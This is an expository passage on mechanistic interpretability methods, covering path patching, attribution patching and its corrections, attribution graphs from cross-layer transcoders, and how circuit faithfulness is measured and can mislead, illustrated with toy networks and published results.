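After an ordinary patch, the altered signal spreads to every later component that reads it. The result therefore combines the component's direct effect on the output with its indirect effects, which pass through later components. ("Indirect" is broader in "pure indirect effect", which covers everything that flows from the prompt through the component by any route.) Suppose that A affects C and that B, which comes between them, is also involved. A may act on C only through B, or A may act on C directly while B reads A's output and boosts or partly cancels it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching can't distinguish these cases.

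Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to tell such cases apart. The researcher chooses a sender, which is the head under study, and a receiver, which can be the final residual stream or an input of a later head. The method takes four runs:

1. Run the network on the clean prompt and save every component's output.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and save every component's output.
3. Run it on the clean prompt with the sender set to its counterfactual output and every other head frozen at its clean output. Save the signal that now arrives at the receiver.
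4. Run it on the clean prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the saved signal. Let everything after the receiver recompute as usual, and measure the change in the logit difference.

In the third run, the other heads are frozen, so the change to the sender can't reach the receiver through them. If the receiver is the final residual stream, nothing after it needs recomputing, and the result is the sender's direct effect on the output.

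Wang and colleagues first tested every head in GPT-2 small with the final stream as the receiver. They found the name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) because patching their paths greatly reduced the logit difference, and the negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) because patching theirs greatly increased it. Head 9.6 clearly helps by this measure, although it seems harmful under ordinary noising with the same kind of counterfactual prompt. The results are compatible because the head writes the right name to the output, and later heads overcompensate when the name is missing. Ordinary denoising did not reliably find the name movers either. When Zhang and Nanda patched single heads between prompts with the names exchanged, only one of the three name movers had an effect that stood out from the average.

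The S-inhibition heads act mainly indirectly. To find them, Wang and colleagues made the name movers' queries the receiver, since the queries determine where those heads attend. Patching the path from each of four heads to these queries lowered the logit difference considerably. Patching all four paths at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers then used the S-inhibition heads as receivers and found the duplicate token and induction heads, tracing the circuit from the output toward the input one connection at a time.

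Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which components the researcher freezes. Wang and colleagues froze the other heads but recomputed the MLP blocks, so the direct effects they measured include any influence that passes through an MLP. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the researcher freezes every component outside the tested path. An MLP block that amplifies a head's signal would add to the head's direct effect under the first rule and to its indirect effect under the second.

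### Testing a whole set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching from single connections to any set of paths through a network. The researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter, feeds the original input to those paths and a different input to all the others, and checks how far the output moves. To summarize the result, they define

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the listed paths intact) / (average change with no paths intact)

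They tried this on induction, the mechanism by which a model repeats a pattern from earlier in a text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model can predict "athan" because "athan" followed "N" before. In the standard account, a previous token head marks "athan" as having come after "N", and an induction head at the second "N" attends to the marked token and copies it. In a two-layer model without MLP blocks, they listed the paths that this account requires and treated all other paths into the two induction heads as unimportant. The listed paths explained 28.2% of what the induction heads did.

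They then added paths in stages:

| Paths added to the standard account | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| None | 28.2% |
| The same tokens, as processed by the first layer's heads | 48.6% |
| Matches of up to three recent tokens instead of one | 55.2% |
| Repetition of earlier tokens whether or not the pattern matches | 73.5% |

The last addition came from examining where the predictions went wrong, which showed that one of the two heads also raised the probability of words such as names simply because they had already appeared. The standard account describes a real mechanism, but most of the effect of these heads depended on information that the account leaves out.

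A high proportion explained does not show that the other paths are idle, as with the two identical circuits that Wang and colleagues imagined. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components, where any set that includes a majority of them explains 100%.

### The recanting witness

Path patching lets a researcher control which route a signal takes, but a path's effect can still depend on the signals on other paths. This is because the residual stream carries every signal both into each layer and around it.

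Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain their method with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁. Each reads the stream and adds its output back, so that

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times in this formula, once for each path from input to output. To patch one path, the researcher changes only that path's x. This is equivalent to giving each path its own copy of the components it uses.

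Let f₀ double its input and f₁ square its input, and let x be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. The clean output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12 and the counterfactual output is 0.

| Path | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the output | 1 | 1 |
| Through f₀ only | 2 | 2 |
| Through f₁ only | 9 − 4 = 5 | 1 |
| Through f₀, then f₁ | 9 − 1 = 8 | 4 |
| Sum | 16 | 8 |

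Neither column adds up to 12. The first two paths have a fixed effect because they never pass through f₁. The other two both pass through f₁, which squares their sum, giving (2 + 1)² = 4 + 1 + 4. The last 4 appears only if both paths carry the clean signal. It is counted twice in noising, because noising either path removes it, and left out in denoising, because restoring one path alone doesn't bring it back.

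Noising only the path through f₀ and then f₁ is also difficult because f₀'s output must be 0 as an input to f₁ and 2 as an input to the network's output, but in an ordinary run it has only one value. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness. The idea goes back to *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005), which worked out when experiments can reveal the effect of one variable on another along selected paths only. In medicine, a recanting witness can make the effect impossible to measure, since no patient can both have a condition and not have it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream creates this situation for every component in a transformer, because whatever a component reads from the stream also travels around it to later layers.

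A neural network is easier to experiment on than a patient because a researcher can copy f₀ and give each copy a different value. This makes it possible to compute the effect of the path through f₀ and f₁, but the researcher must still choose whether the other path into f₁ carries the clean or the counterfactual signal. The effect is 8 of the 12 points (67%) with the clean signal and 4 (33%) with the counterfactual one.

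## Attribution of an output to components

The effects of patching individual components rarely add up to the total effect, because components interact. Attribution methods score every component at once. Some divide the output into portions that sum to the whole by construction, while others use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component without running the patches.

### Direct logit attribution

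Because the final residual stream is a sum, a researcher can split any logit exactly into one term per component, which is called direct logit attribution. Let c₁ to cₙ be the vectors that the components add at the last position, and let h₀ be the vector for the token itself. Let u be the direction in the stream that raises "Mary" relative to "John", and let s be the number by which the last normalization step divides the stream. Then

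logit difference = (u · h₀)/s + (u · c₁)/s + … + (u · cₙ)/s

Normalization in GPT-2 also subtracts an average and adds a constant, but the subtraction can go into u and the constant simply becomes one more term. An invented split of a logit difference of 4 might look like this:

| Component | Portion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First name mover | +5.0 | 125% |
| Second name mover | +2.0 | 50% |
| Negative name mover | −3.5 | −87.5% |
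| Everything else | +0.5 | 12.5% |
| Sum | 4.0 | 100% |

The shares add up to 100%, but one is 125% and another is negative. The 125% means only that the other terms together subtract 1 from the logit difference.

The split also treats s as a fixed number, although s depends on the whole stream. Suppose the stream has two entries, one component writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4). If normalization divides the stream by its length, which is 5, and the score is the first entry after normalization, then the score is 3/5 = 0.6 and the second component's portion is zero. Without that component, the length falls to 3 and the score rises to 1. The second component lowered the score by lengthening the stream, an effect the split misses because it holds s fixed.

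A larger omission is any effect a component has through later components. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small act mainly by redirecting the name movers' attention, so their own terms include little of their influence. In the toy network of rules R, planner P and backup B, the direct contributions are 4, 6 and 0. P is credited with 60% of the score, although removing it lowers the score by only 10%.

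### Estimating patches from gradients

Exact patching captures indirect effects but needs a separate run for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, note that Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion places to patch on a prompt of 1,024 tokens if each neuron counts separately at each position. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a straight-line estimate:

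estimated effect = (z′ − z) · ∂m/∂z

Here z is the component's activation on the clean prompt, and z′ is its activation on the counterfactual prompt. The gradient ∂m/∂z is the rate at which m, the measure of behavior, changes as the activation moves away from z. Running the network once on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass, a calculation also used in training, gives the gradients for all components at once.

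The estimate is good if the gradient stays about the same all the way from z to z′. It fails when the response has saturated. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, and the first token's attention score is 8 higher than the second's. The first token then gets a weight of 0.9997. If a patch makes its score 8 lower than the second's, its weight falls to 0.0003, and nearly all the attention moves to the second token. But the gradient of the weight at the original scores is only about 0.0003, so the predicted change is 16 × 0.0003, or about 0.005, while the true change is 0.999.

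Integrated gradients, an older method for attributing outputs to inputs, averages the gradient at several points along the path between the two states. With five evenly spaced points from the deficit of 8 to the lead of 8, the estimate for this head becomes 0.95. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) applied the idea to edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores the connections between components (GPT-2 small has 32,491). Their version, EAP-IG, blends the token vectors of the two prompts in different proportions, runs the network on each blend and averages the gradients. Five blends are usually enough.

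On each of six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact patching effects, higher than EAP's. But EAP-IG's total estimation error was not consistently lower, and EAP ranked the full set of connections more accurately. EAP-IG did better mainly among the 50 or so most important connections, which matter most for finding a circuit. Even so, on IOI its circuits recovered only about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits chosen by exact patching recovered more than 80%.

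Kramár and colleagues fixed attribution patching differently, with a method called AtP*. One of its two changes applies to the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. This avoids the saturation in the example above and takes less extra computation than two runs of the network.

The other change deals with cancellation. If a component's direct effect is +10 and its indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. Estimating the indirect effect as −9.9, an error of only 10%, gives a total of 0.1. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking a layer that carries part of the indirect effect stops the cancellation. In open language models from the Pythia family with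 up to 12 billion parameters, AtP* missed fewer important components than plain attribution patching. But the average doesn't estimate a component's portion of the output, because it has no sign and is designed to exclude cancellation. Kramár and colleagues use it to choose which components to patch exactly.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the remaining error for heads and neurons to the way later layers respond to a patch. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network's response (r = 0.04). This need not contradict the success of the AtP* repair, because queries and keys feed directly into the step that saturates. Zhang and Wang add a second-order term to the estimate:

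corrected effect = δ · g + ½ δ · Hδ

where δ is the change in activation, g is the gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the measure. When the change is too large for one correction, they divide it into steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
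|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too slow to run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Too slow to run |

With five steps, the corrected estimates were close to exact patching on IOI in four of the five models tested, but no method came close on factual recall. Such errors can also leave a component out of a circuit. On IOI in GPT-2, head 4.11, one of the previous token heads, ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

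Another method, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025), passes credit backward using coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation instead of ordinary gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation redistributes an output's score through the network one layer at a time. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on IOI, this change raised the correlation with exact patching from 0.006 to 0.956, using the same amount of computation. A high correlation means the estimates have the right relative sizes, but they could all still be too large or too small.

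*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied RelP to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. RelP found better circuits than integrated gradients in almost all of the paper's comparisons, using one backward pass instead of ten. In the paper's version of RelP, the portions within each layer add up to the same total, so adding portions from different layers would count the same credit repeatedly.

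The scores also depend on which prompts the researcher samples. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a public comparison of circuit-finding methods, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that some connections have positive EAP-IG scores in one sample of a task's prompts and negative scores in another. One team improved its circuits by resampling the data and discarding connections whose scores had inconsistent signs.

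### Attribution graphs

The methods so far attribute outputs to heads, neurons or connections, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) instead attributes outputs to features, which are learned units that tend to respond to one recognizable concept. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the original network's MLP blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Only a few features are active on any token.

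Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy predictions by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make three adjustments:

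1. They record the transcoder's error at every layer and position and add it back as a constant, called an error node.
2. They freeze the attention weights at the values that the original model gave them on this prompt.
3. They freeze the numbers by which the normalization steps divide the stream.

The adjusted model reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly, whatever the quality of the transcoder. Every direct influence of one feature on another is now linear. The strength of an edge in the resulting attribution graph is

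edge from feature A to feature B = (activation of A) × (weight from A to B)

and the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, before the threshold that decides whether it is active. As in direct logit attribution, the portions sum to the whole because the researcher has frozen whatever would prevent it.

Freezing attention leaves part of the mechanism out of the graph. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts "Sally" by induction. Its graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. On an IOI prompt, freezing attention would also leave out how the S-inhibition heads turn attention away from "John".

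Error nodes hide another part, because they have no inputs for a researcher to trace. In one graph, for a prompt that used scrambled spelling to request malicious code, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. Circuits built from sparse autoencoders, which find features by reconstructing activations instead of imitating MLP blocks, have similar gaps. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the circuits researchers had interpreted in one such study recovered only 21% of the model's behavior, and that removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

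Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than error nodes. Both use the absolute values of the edges, rescaled so that the edges into each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. The replacement score is the proportion of path strength reaching the output that comes from paths that start at the prompt's tokens and pass only through features. The completeness score is more lenient because it averages, over all nodes, the proportion of each node's input that does not come from an error node, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

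| Transcoder and model | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate transcoder for each layer, 18-layer model | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Cross-layer, 18-layer model | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Cross-layer, earlier training method, Qwen3-8B | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-layer, fixed number of active features, Qwen3-8B | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The first two rows are for a single example prompt from Ameisen and colleagues. The last two are averages over 100 prompts from *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). That paper fixed the total number of active features per token, but how they were divided among the layers was learned during training. The models and prompts differ, so only scores for the same model are comparable.

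The replacement score ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative, so a score of 0.61 doesn't mean that the features supply 61% of the logit. Suppose that a feature fed only by the prompt's tokens adds 10 to the output and an error node subtracts 8, leaving 2. The replacement score is 10/18, or 0.56, although the feature's signed share of the output is 500%. If the error node added 8 instead, the score would still be 0.56.

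### Circuits with a missing step

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which may produce the same outputs as the original network through different computations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small hand-built network whose mechanism is known. The network has two layers and four inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer computes whether a and b differ and whether c and d differ. The second layer computes whether both pairs differ.

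A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but with no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table, detecting combinations of the original inputs and writing both the intermediate results and the final answer. The transcoder had turned a two-step circuit into a sum of one-step circuits. Since it made no errors, its graphs would have no active error nodes and perfect replacement and completeness scores.

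The training objective encourages this because it penalizes active features but adds little penalty when an already active feature writes to more layers. One early feature therefore incurs a smaller penalty than an early feature and a later one. Zhuo and colleagues saw a related pattern in Qwen3-8B, where training gave the first layers more active features than their difficulty seemed to require. Ameisen and colleagues had already noted the risk. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another across layers, which the cross-layer graph did not show.

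The evidence for missing steps in real language models is preliminary. In one case, Gemma-2-2B completed a memorized software license with the word "sell". Separate transcoders for each layer had features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling". The features also responded to verb lists in unrelated text. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features, and its graph suggested pure memorization. The suppression experiment is good evidence that the verb features affect the output, but it can't settle which graph is more accurate because nobody knows the full mechanism.

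In the hand-built network, the transcoder's one-step description predicts the right output on every input but makes a wrong prediction about interventions. If a researcher stops the first layer's results from reaching the second, the real network can no longer compute the answer. According to the transcoder's circuit, the network should still produce it, because the first-layer features write the answer directly. This error matters even when the outputs match, because a share of control describes the effects of interventions.

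Arora and colleagues avoid reconstruction error by tracing the model's own neurons. On a test of subject–verb agreement, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the measured behavior. Their method still freezes the attention weights when it assigns credit.

### Portions and effects

A component's portion need not be the amount of the output that the component causes, even when the portions sum to the whole, as the toy network shows. Its score is 4r + 6p + 5b(1 − p), and the intact network scores 10. For integrated gradients, suppose the researcher turns all three components on together, from t = 0 to t = 1. The gradient for P is then 6 − 5t, which averages 3.5, and the gradient for B is 5(1 − t), which averages 2.5.

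| Component | Direct portion | Integrated gradients | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| P | 6 | 3.5 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The first two methods both divide the whole score, but they assign different shares to P and B, so shares that add up to 10 don't show that a division is right. Neither method gives the effect of removing P, which lowers the score by 1. Integrated gradients also depends on states where the planner is partly on, and the real network might never enter them.

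A real component's total effect can differ from its portion by much more than P's does. Kramár and colleagues compared direct and total patching effects for neurons in Pythia-12B on a prompt about cities and countries. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77. For two of the neurons that plain attribution patching had missed most badly, the ratios were 5.35 and 12.2, so the rest of the network canceled most of their direct effect.

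Attribution graphs include indirect paths, and Ameisen and colleagues tested how well they predict the effects of interventions. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. This is good enough to find candidates for an experiment. The graphs predicted the sizes of effects less reliably, and the discrepancies grew over later layers. Removing a feature's contribution was often not enough to change the model's output noticeably, so the researchers had to push the feature well below zero, to a negative multiple of its original activation.

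## Faithfulness of a circuit run on its own

Ablation and patching usually change one component, or a few paths, and leave the rest of the network running. To test a whole circuit, researchers do the reverse. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behavior remains, which they call the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

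faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the measure of behavior, usually the logit difference. C is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it does only as well as the fully ablated network and 1 if it matches the full network, so researchers read a score of 0.87 as "87% of the behavior explained".

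Subtracting m(∅) matters when the fully ablated network still gets some answers right. Suppose a task has three possible answers, and the full network is right 90% of the time, the circuit 60%, and the fully ablated network 33%, by guessing. The circuit has two thirds of the full network's accuracy, but it recovers only 27 of the 57 percentage points above guessing, so its faithfulness is 47%.

The faithfulness scores of separate parts of a network need not add up to 100%. In the toy network of rules R, planner P and backup B, P alone scores 6 out of 10, so its faithfulness is 60%. R and B together score 9, so theirs is 90%, for a total of 150%. P's removal share is 100% minus the faithfulness of everything else, or 10%. Faithfulness measures whether a set of components is enough to produce the behavior, while the removal share measures whether that set is necessary.

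### Completeness and minimality

R and P together score 10, so a circuit made up of just these two has a faithfulness of 100%, although it leaves out B. Wang and colleagues introduced two further criteria to catch such omissions and to keep circuits from growing too large. A circuit is complete if it and the full network still behave alike after a researcher removes the same components from both. For a set K of components in the circuit,

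incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(N without K)|

where F is the average score. This should be small for every possible K. In the toy network, removing P leaves the circuit with only R, which scores 4, but leaves the full network with R and B, which score 9. The incompleteness is 5, half of the intact score. Anyone who relied on this circuit would badly misjudge what the network does when its planner fails.

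A circuit is minimal if every component in it matters to the task. Simply removing each component in turn would be too strict a test, because removing B from the intact toy network changes nothing. Wang and colleagues instead require that for every component v there is some set K for which

minimality score = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. Once P is gone, removing B lowers the score from 9 to 4, so B belongs in the circuit.

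The IOI circuit does well on some of these tests. Its average logit difference differs from the full model's 3.56 by 0.46, or 13%, which gives the published faithfulness of 87%. This version of faithfulness does not subtract the score of the fully ablated model. Every head passes the minimality test, although for some heads the largest effect Wang and colleagues found was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

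Completeness is harder to check because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues removed 10 random sets of heads, or one group at a time, the circuit and the model stayed close. They then searched for the worst case by adding heads to the removed set K one by one, choosing each to widen the gap. The largest gap was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what most of them had in common.

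A smaller circuit with no backup or negative name movers had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, so by faithfulness alone it is better than the 26-head circuit. But it failed even the easier completeness tests, where the full model did much better than this circuit after the same removals. The worst-case search found similarly large gaps between each circuit and the full model.

### How the choice of test moves the score

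Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or entire paths
- which value to insert
- whether to treat token positions separately
- whether to use noising or denoising
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

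"Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust" (Miller et al., 2024) compares seven earlier works, no two of which made the same six choices about how to ablate the model. It then retests the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, changing one choice at a time.

| Change to the published IOI test | Effect on measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
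| Insert values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads |
| Ignore the positions at which each head is supposed to act | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that name the subject first, instead of the indirect object | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages | Substantially higher |

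The first change is a particular problem for the published result. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating the other connections at those positions matches their description best, and it gives a median score well above 100%. Taken at face value, that score means the circuit's output favors the right name by a wider margin than the full model's does.

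The last change, averaging each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the averages, requires no new experiment. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%, because the full model barely prefers either name on the second prompt, so a small change there becomes a huge percentage. In the real data, some prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. Even within the middle half of the prompts, scores could differ by up to 50 percentage points. An average near 87% therefore partly reflects the circuit overshooting on some prompts and falling short on others, with the errors canceling.

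The scores of two other circuits also changed with the testing method. The docstring circuit is part of a small four-layer model that completes the descriptions of variables in Python code. Its discoverers also described it as a set of connections but tested whole heads, inserting values from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections, the circuit scored much better with averages than with values from other prompts. The result with averages would have strengthened the discoverers' confidence in their circuit, while the result with values from other prompts would have weakened it. The circuit scored low when restricted to its stated token positions, which suggests that some of the work happens at other positions.

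The sports-player circuit in Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When values from another prompt replaced everything outside the circuit, it never gave the right answer. The other prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so the inserted values favored a wrong answer. This spoofing, which Li and Janson described, lowered accuracy below the 33% expected from guessing. The test is somewhat unfair because the researchers who found the circuit were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find every component involved.

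Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, Miller and colleagues recommend ablating connections when testing a circuit made of connections. But there is usually no right choice of inserted value, as they show with a small transformer compiled by Tracr. The transformer outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every prompt. The circuit must include this connection when tested with zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not when tested with resampling, which leaves it intact.

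An earlier comparison tested three circuit-finding algorithms that rely on resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and none fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the correct answer and adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections, all three recovered it perfectly. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For IOI, zero ablation tests whether a circuit can both predict that a name comes next and pick the right one. Mean ablation tests only whether it can pick the right name when the rest of the network supplies the information that a name comes next.

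### Comparison with random circuits

A score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would score. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the usual criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits, two of them from compiled transformers. The other four were the IOI circuit, the docstring circuit, an induction circuit, and a greater-than circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

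Three of the tests are strict:

1. **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
2. **Independence.** After the circuit is gone, the remaining network's score should have no statistical relation to the full model's score.
3. **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a random connection that the researchers have added to it.

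| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test does not account for the size of a difference. A circuit fails if it falls slightly short of the model on every prompt, but it can pass if it makes large errors in both directions. A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure, because it only means the test detected no difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

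The IOI circuit failed Shi and colleagues' minimality test, although Wang and colleagues had found that every head in it matters. These results may not conflict, because the tests differ. Wang and colleagues tested heads and looked for the circumstances in which each one mattered most, while Shi and colleagues tested single connections with the rest of the circuit in place. A connection used only by a backup head could easily look unnecessary in the second test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and about half of the greater-than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

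The more lenient tests compare each circuit with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained models also did more damage than removing the same number of random connections from outside that circuit.

One result casts doubt on measuring a circuit by how much damage removing it does. On the IOI and greater-than tasks, replacing only the circuit's signals with those from an altered prompt did more damage than replacing every signal in the model. This may be because a model with all its signals replaced gives its normal answer to the altered prompt, while a model with only some replaced has to combine signals from two prompts. The pattern disappeared with zero ablation.

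### Scoring across circuit sizes

Comparing two circuit-finding methods raises a further problem, because larger circuits tend to be more faithful and the whole network always scores 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore have each method produce a series of circuits, from 0.1% of the network's connections up to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion k of the connections, the benchmark's two metrics are

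CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the average faithfulness over all sizes, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the average gap between the circuit and the full model, and 0 is best. Suppose a method's circuits score 1.4 at half of the sizes and 0.6 at the other half. CPR is then 1.0, which looks like a perfect match, but CMD is 0.4.

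Mueller and colleagues introduced two metrics because researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two goals. CPR is suited to finding components that help the model do the task, while CMD is suited to finding everything that affects its answer, including components that make the answer worse. The following scores for IOI in GPT-2 small come from Arad and colleagues, who ran the 2025 shared task on this benchmark. EAP and EAP-IG use gradients to score connections, and in every row except the first they use values from counterfactual prompts.

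| Method | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| EAP-IG with unstable connections removed and a new selection rule | 0.02 | 1.89 |
| Combination of four methods | 0.03 | 2.43 |

A CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over all sizes, the circuits' preference for the right name was 2.43 times the full model's. A circuit can exceed the model's preference by leaving out components that reduce it, such as the negative name movers. "Percent of behavior explained" is therefore the wrong description of such a score. For any one series of circuits, CPR can't differ from 1 by more than CMD, so these methods must have built different circuits for the two metrics.

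Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits in the shared task, and there was no overall winner. Combining several methods gave the best CPR scores, while filtering out unstable connections did especially well on CMD. Methods that did well on one model often didn't on another. For example, a method that scored whole paths had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, where random circuits score 0.72.

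Exact patching, which patches every connection separately, was also unreliable in the original benchmark. It gave the best CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small, 0.02, but a poor 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG's estimates gave 0.03. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts for exact patching because it is slow. They add that it tests connections one at a time, while a faithfulness test ablates many at once.

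### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the better of two circuits has the higher faithfulness score. They compared only circuits of equal size for the same task. The faithfulness score was the similarity between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's on 100 prompts. The behavioral score was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts or, for the greater-than task, how often it gave a valid later year. A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with the lower behavioral score has the higher faithfulness score.

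They ran four automatic methods 30 times each on IOI, greater-than, docstring completion and acronym completion. Besides EAP and EAP-IG, they used ACDC, which patches connections one at a time and removes those that make little difference, and Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep. The losses in the table are the average difference in the yardstick, in percentage points, between the two circuits of a misranked pair.

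| Method | Misranked with resampling | Loss | Misranked with zero ablation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |

Faithfulness under resampling ranks pairs correctly much more often than not, whereas a score unrelated to behavior would misrank about half of the pairs that differ. When it misranks a pair, the circuit with the higher score usually performs only slightly worse than the other. Each circuit ran on 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement values, or 300 runs, so one percentage point is about three runs. Many of the misranked pairs were nearly tied.

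Some errors were much larger. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues swapped some components of published circuits for others, which rules out the search method as the source of the problem. With resampling, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four tasks. With zero ablation, it misranked 53.4% of pairs on greater-than, and in those pairs the circuit with the higher score did worse on the yardstick by an average of 25.5 points.

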